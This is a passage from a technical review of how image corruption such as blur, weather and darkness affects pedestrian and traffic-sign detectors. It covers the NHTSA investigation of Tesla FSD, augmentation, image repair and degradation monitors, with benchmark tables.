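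Hüger compared three ways of choosing 200 frames from a set of 1,000 in the Zenseact Open Dataset, using a small YOLOv8 detector. "Critical failures", frames that belong to a risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian, made up 34.0% of the frames chosen at random, 35.0% of those chosen with a simple rule of thumb and 98.5% of those chosen by risk.

The improvement is smaller than it looks because 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to no risk slice, so by definition they could not count as critical failures. A random choice of 200 frames would include about 73 eligible ones, of which 68 were critical failures. That is roughly 93%, compared with 98.5% for the risk-based choice. Almost every eligible frame contained a missed pedestrian, so the method mainly avoided ineligible frames.

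The detector also influenced which frames were eligible, because three of the slices (small pedestrians, people near vehicles and crowds) depend on detector boxes. If the detector misses everyone in a well-lit, sharp frame, the frame gets no tag, however dangerous the situation is. This may be why the miss rate was lower in the high-risk set (87.3%) than in the random one (95.5%). Hüger acknowledges the partial coupling and warns against treating the figures as estimates of robustness. With miss rates this high, the figures are also a poor guide to how a production system would perform.

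The coverage report is the more useful part. It revealed that night made up 0.2% of the pool, or two frames. If a detector passed both, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at night would still be

$$1-0.05^{1/2}\approx 78\%$$

About 300 independent frames without a failure would lower that limit to 1%. Artificially darkened images could make the slice large enough, but a detector's success on them would not be good evidence about real darkness unless someone had checked that results on the two are related.

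The report can mislead about blur because the prototype always labels the least sharp 10% of frames as blurred, however sharp they are. A fixed sharpness limit in physical units, such as a minimum MTF50, would avoid this.

### The US investigation of Tesla's cameras

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. FSD is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA opened the evaluation after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian.

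On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as a sign that the problem may be real and significant. The closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

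The summary also mentions further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under review. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to its system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine original crashes.

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a defect or that a defect caused these crashes. The alleged defect is that the system fails to notice degraded vision and warn the driver, whereas a corruption test usually measures only whether a detector misses pedestrians. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven in similar conditions.

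In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for some of the missing data. It requests monthly mileage in each driving mode and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests the time between the appearance of an obstruction, its recognition and the warning. Published answers would allow a direct comparison with corruption tests, but Land Line reports that nearly all the documents now on the investigation's page are redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

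Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, from October 2026, reports that the investigation is still under way and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash is not yet evidence about either.

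Rules that require tests of the whole vehicle would give better evidence than crash reports alone. Automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory on light vehicles in the United States in 2029, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. China has published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for systems that can drive without constant supervision. Digital Trends reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

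## Training and warning methods that reduce the losses

Developers can reduce the losses by changing the images a detector learns from, repairing each camera frame before detection, or adding a monitor that signals when the view is poor. The first two methods are meant to help the detector find more pedestrians and signs. A monitor doesn't improve detection, but it lets the vehicle slow down when the detector is likely to miss something.

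### Altered training images

Data augmentation alters training images at random, usually keeping their labels. When an alteration destroys a cue the network relies on, the network makes errors, and training shifts it towards cues that survive. Blurring leaves mainly outlines. Erasing rectangles leaves some parts of the body visible, which is often enough to detect a pedestrian, since a network trained only on the lower half of the body found most pedestrians. Random cropping shows objects at new sizes, at the image border and with less background.

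If an erased rectangle covers a whole pedestrian and the label stays, the network learns to report people who aren't visible. But deleting the label of everyone the rectangle touches teaches the network to ignore half-hidden people. The rectangles should also fall on the background and vary in colour, or the network may learn to treat a grey box as evidence of a person.

As described earlier, pasted shapes were a poor substitute for photographs of hidden signs, but training on altered images that included crops more than halved one car detector's performance loss under cropping.

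Stylised training goes further by using repainted photographs, which in the work of Michaelis and colleagues keep their shapes but have scrambled colours and surface detail. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this could help. When the researchers raised the share of white trucks in the training images from 75% to 90%, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on similarly biased test images but fell by 21% on the original ones. The detector had evidently learned to use the colour as a shortcut.

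The 2019 results for stylised training, in COCO-style AP, were as follows:

| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 36.3 | 18.2 |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 |

On Cityscapes, training on both original and stylised images had almost no effect on the detector's clean-image score. On COCO, it raised the score by 2.2 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 1.7 on clean ones. Training only on stylised images lowered the COCO detector's score even on corrupted images, although the detector kept a larger share of its clean score under corruption. Combining the two kinds of image requires no new labels but doubles the number of training images.

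Newer augmentation methods do better on the same street scenes. *GIFT* (2026) compares several of them on Cityscapes-C, all with Faster R-CNN. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and OA-DG treats objects and background differently when it alters and mixes images. The last row shows a different approach, a backbone with much broader pretraining. The share kept and the blur average are calculated from the published scores.

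| Method | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Share kept | Four blur types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36% | 13.5 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 18.1 | 46% | 15.5 |
| OA-DG | 43.4 | 21.8 | 50% | 18.1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 backbone | 44.0 | 29.3 | 67% | 27.0 |

OA-DG raised the corrupted score by 6.4 points without lowering the clean one. *GIFT* also lists stylised training, which scored 36.3 on clean images and 17.2 on corrupted ones. These figures are identical to the 2019 scores for training on both original and stylised images. However, the 2019 scores used the strict COCO-style AP, while *GIFT* gives its measure as AP50. Either that row isn't comparable with the others or *GIFT* mislabels its measure.

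### Why one corruption does not prepare a detector for another

Michaelis and colleagues cite an earlier classification study in which fine-tuning on one type of corruption did not improve performance on others. This can happen when two corruptions call for roughly opposite processing, as blur and noise do. To recover digit strokes that blur has reduced to about 4% of their contrast, a network has to amplify detail at that scale about 24 times, which amplifies any noise at that scale equally. A network trained on noisy images learns instead to average neighbouring pixels and discard fine detail.

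For the same reason, a test can't show how a network will cope with unexpected damage if the network was trained on the same corruptions, as apparently happened on Virtual KITTI. It only measures how well the network has learned to handle that particular kind of damage.

Some corruptions are near-copies of others, so excluding the exact test corruptions from training isn't enough to test a detector on unfamiliar ones. Measured by MTF50, a defocus disc of radius $r$ is about as strong as a Gaussian with σ = 0.53$r$. Training on Gaussian blur therefore exposes a detector to something very close to the benchmark's defocus blur.

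*RESBev* reports separate results for conditions seen in training and for new ones. The system was trained on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. The new conditions are snow, darkness, noise, a failed camera and a third kind of attack. Some of these resemble the training conditions, and neither set includes blur.

High scores after augmentation need the same scrutiny. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) reports that detectors trained with random blur and noise kept between 92.0% and 97.1% of their clean score on degraded drone images of vehicles. To the extent that the test images were also blurred or noisy, these figures measure performance on kinds of damage the detectors had seen in training.

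### Do larger or pretrained models lose less?

A model can keep a larger share of its score simply because it starts higher, as the 2019 comparison of backbones showed. This is also true of Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector in that benchmark. Its COCO score fell from 50.6 to 32.7, so it kept 65%, but it lost about 18 points, about as many as the basic Faster R-CNN.

The DINOv2 backbone, whose weights were frozen during detection training, is better evidence of a real reduction. In the Cityscapes-C comparison, the detector using it scored less than two points above the ordinary Faster R-CNN on clean images but lost 14.7 points under corruption instead of 26.8. The two backbones differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these helped. DINOv2's pretraining images may also have included blurred and noisy photographs, in which case the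 test corruptions were not entirely new to it.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in driving scenes with detectors trained on clear daytime images. Ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 35.8 on clear nights and 14.2 on rainy nights, a loss of 60%. The detector using DINOv2 scored 55.4 and 43.4, a loss of 22%. The clear and rainy images show different scenes, but that is true for both detectors.

Fine-tuning a pretrained backbone raises the starting point more than it improves robustness. A method called SoMA lifted the clean Cityscapes score from 44.0 with the frozen backbone to 53.5, a gain of 9.5 points, but the average over the four blur types rose by only 3.9. *GIFT* tries to limit this by restricting how the weights can change. It multiplies them by a series of reflections,

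$$H=I-2vv^{\top},\qquad \lVert v\rVert=1$$

which preserve the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, and adds a small adjustment for each channel. The added trainable parameters amount to less than 1% of the backbone, and the paper reports a 7.9% improvement in mPC over the previous best method on Cityscapes-C.

The results for vision-language models are less consistent. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) finds that models with higher scores on clean images generally keep a larger share of that score on corrupted ones, but that this share differs only slightly between versions of YOLO-World or of GLIP. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), YOLO-World's score on COCO approached zero under the strongest noise and pixelation. To reduce such losses, that paper keeps adapting the detector on incoming test images, which need no labels.

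Pathak and colleagues traced robustness mainly to the image backbone. They also found that similar backbones failed at similar depths in the network, whatever their pretraining, and that language recovered little once the visual features had degraded. CLIP's small loss on tiny sign crops is some evidence that language can help, but that result concerns classification rather than detection. A text-trained detector's ability to recognise more kinds of object is therefore not enough reason to expect it to withstand blur.

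### Repairing the frame before looking for signs

In *DFR-TSD*, Ahmed, Kamal and Hasan (2020) left the sign detector unchanged and tried to repair damaged frames before detection. In their system, built for the CURE-TSD videos, a classifier shrinks each frame to 512 by 512 pixels and labels it as rain, snow, haze, dirty lens, lens blur or undamaged. A separate enhancement network handles each kind of damage, and undamaged frames skip this step. One network then finds the signs and another identifies them.

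The enhancers learn from pairs of damaged and original frames. Their training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{pixels}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{features}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first two terms compare the repaired sign with the original, in pixel values and in the edges and fine details that a pretrained network extracts, and ignore the rest of the frame. The last term is the fixed sign detector's error on the repaired frame, so the enhancer learns to produce signs that this detector can find, whether or not they look good to a person.

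| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on undamaged video | 83.6% | 34.8% |
| Same detector, retrained with damaged video | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Enhancer trained on whole frames | 93.2% | 60.7% |
| Enhancer trained on sign regions | 93.0% | 64.7% |
| Sign regions, with feature and detector terms | 91.1% | 70.7% |

Repairing the images doubled recall, while retraining the detector added less than 5 points. In the paper's results, whole-frame enhancement accounts for 25.9 of the 35.9 points gained, which contradicts the paper's description of it as offering "very limited improvement". The focus on signs and the extra terms add the rest.

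Lens blur was among the easiest conditions to repair. Recall was 80.7% at the mildest level and 73.8% at the strongest, compared with 80.2% on undamaged video. Recall in the heaviest snow was 44.7%. In haze, it was 59.0% even at the mildest level, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to having half as much training data. Another possible cause is that the haze clips show only real roads, while the figure for undamaged video also includes simulated drives.

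All these tests used damage the enhancers had trained on, at the same five strengths. Real lens blur would probably be harder to undo, because the sensor adds noise after the blur and sharpening amplifies that noise.

The system also depends on identifying the condition correctly. Its classifier was right in 99.98% of cases and misclassified only some of the mildest snow and dirt as undamaged video, but the same software had generated the damage in the training and test videos. The classifier picks one of six labels, so it cannot identify motion blur, which has no label, or fully describe a rainy drive with a dirty lens, which needs two. The study covers five of the dataset's 12 conditions, and each additional condition requires training another enhancer. Running an enhancer on each damaged frame also adds computation before sign detection.

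### Detecting that the image is degraded

In their work on degradation manifolds, Becker and colleagues add a small network that estimates how far a frame is from normal image quality, without repairing the image or changing the detector. The network takes features from several layers of the detector's backbone and condenses them into a vector $z$ of length 1.

The network is trained on pairs of different photographs that have undergone the same random sequence of alterations, such as blur followed by compression. Training makes the vectors of each pair more similar and the vectors of images with different damage less similar. The vectors should therefore depend little on the scene, so that a street and a kitchen with the same damage get similar ones. To make the network sensitive to small losses of detail, training also enlarges the middle of each damaged image and teaches the network to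 separate it from the original version.

The average vector of clean images, $\mu$, serves as the reference. A new frame receives the score

$$S=1-z^{\top}\mu$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. If the score exceeds a threshold set on clean images, the system raises a warning.

The usual measure for such a monitor is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On COCO images with mixed corruptions, the results were:

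| Monitor | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| A detector's own confidence | 52.9% | 77.7% |
| BRISQUE, a general image-quality score | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from degraded | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Degradation manifold with YOLOv10 | 88.6% | 97.1% |

Confidence is a poor warning signal because a detector that misses everyone in a ruined image gives nearly the same output as it would for an empty road. On KITTI, the manifold reached 94.2% to 98.5% without further training.

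The monitor looks less effective when its threshold is fixed. When set to warn on 5% of clean images, it missed 26% of degraded images at the mildest level and 9% at the strongest. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-warning rate produces one false warning every two seconds on average, so a vehicle would have to combine the scores of many frames.

Some kinds of damage are much harder to detect. The monitor detected defocus and motion blur from the 2019 benchmark almost perfectly, but its AUROC for the mildest spatter was only 55%. It could not distinguish four of the five levels of artificial darkening from clean images. Its AUROC for heavy rain in BDD100K was 65%, which rose to 89% after the monitor was also trained on synthetic weather.

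The score is also a poor measure of how much the damage reduces AP. Across 120 combinations of corruption and severity, those that were easier to recognise generally caused larger losses of AP (rank correlation 0.85). But the linear correlation was only 0.41, and under defocus blur the average score tended to fall as the blur got stronger.

The monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds per image, about 4% of the total processing time. It may need a new threshold for a different camera and retraining for a different detector.

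The monitor's benefit depends on what the vehicle does with the warning. Suppose a detector finds 600 of 1,000 pedestrians in badly degraded frames, one per frame, and the monitor flags 91% of those frames. The warnings don't help the detector find more pedestrians. But if the flags are unrelated to the misses, about 364 of the 400 missed pedestrians are in flagged frames, so the car could already have slowed down or alerted the driver. The other 36 are in frames with no warning. The monitor also gives no warning when a parked van hides a pedestrian and the image is sharp.
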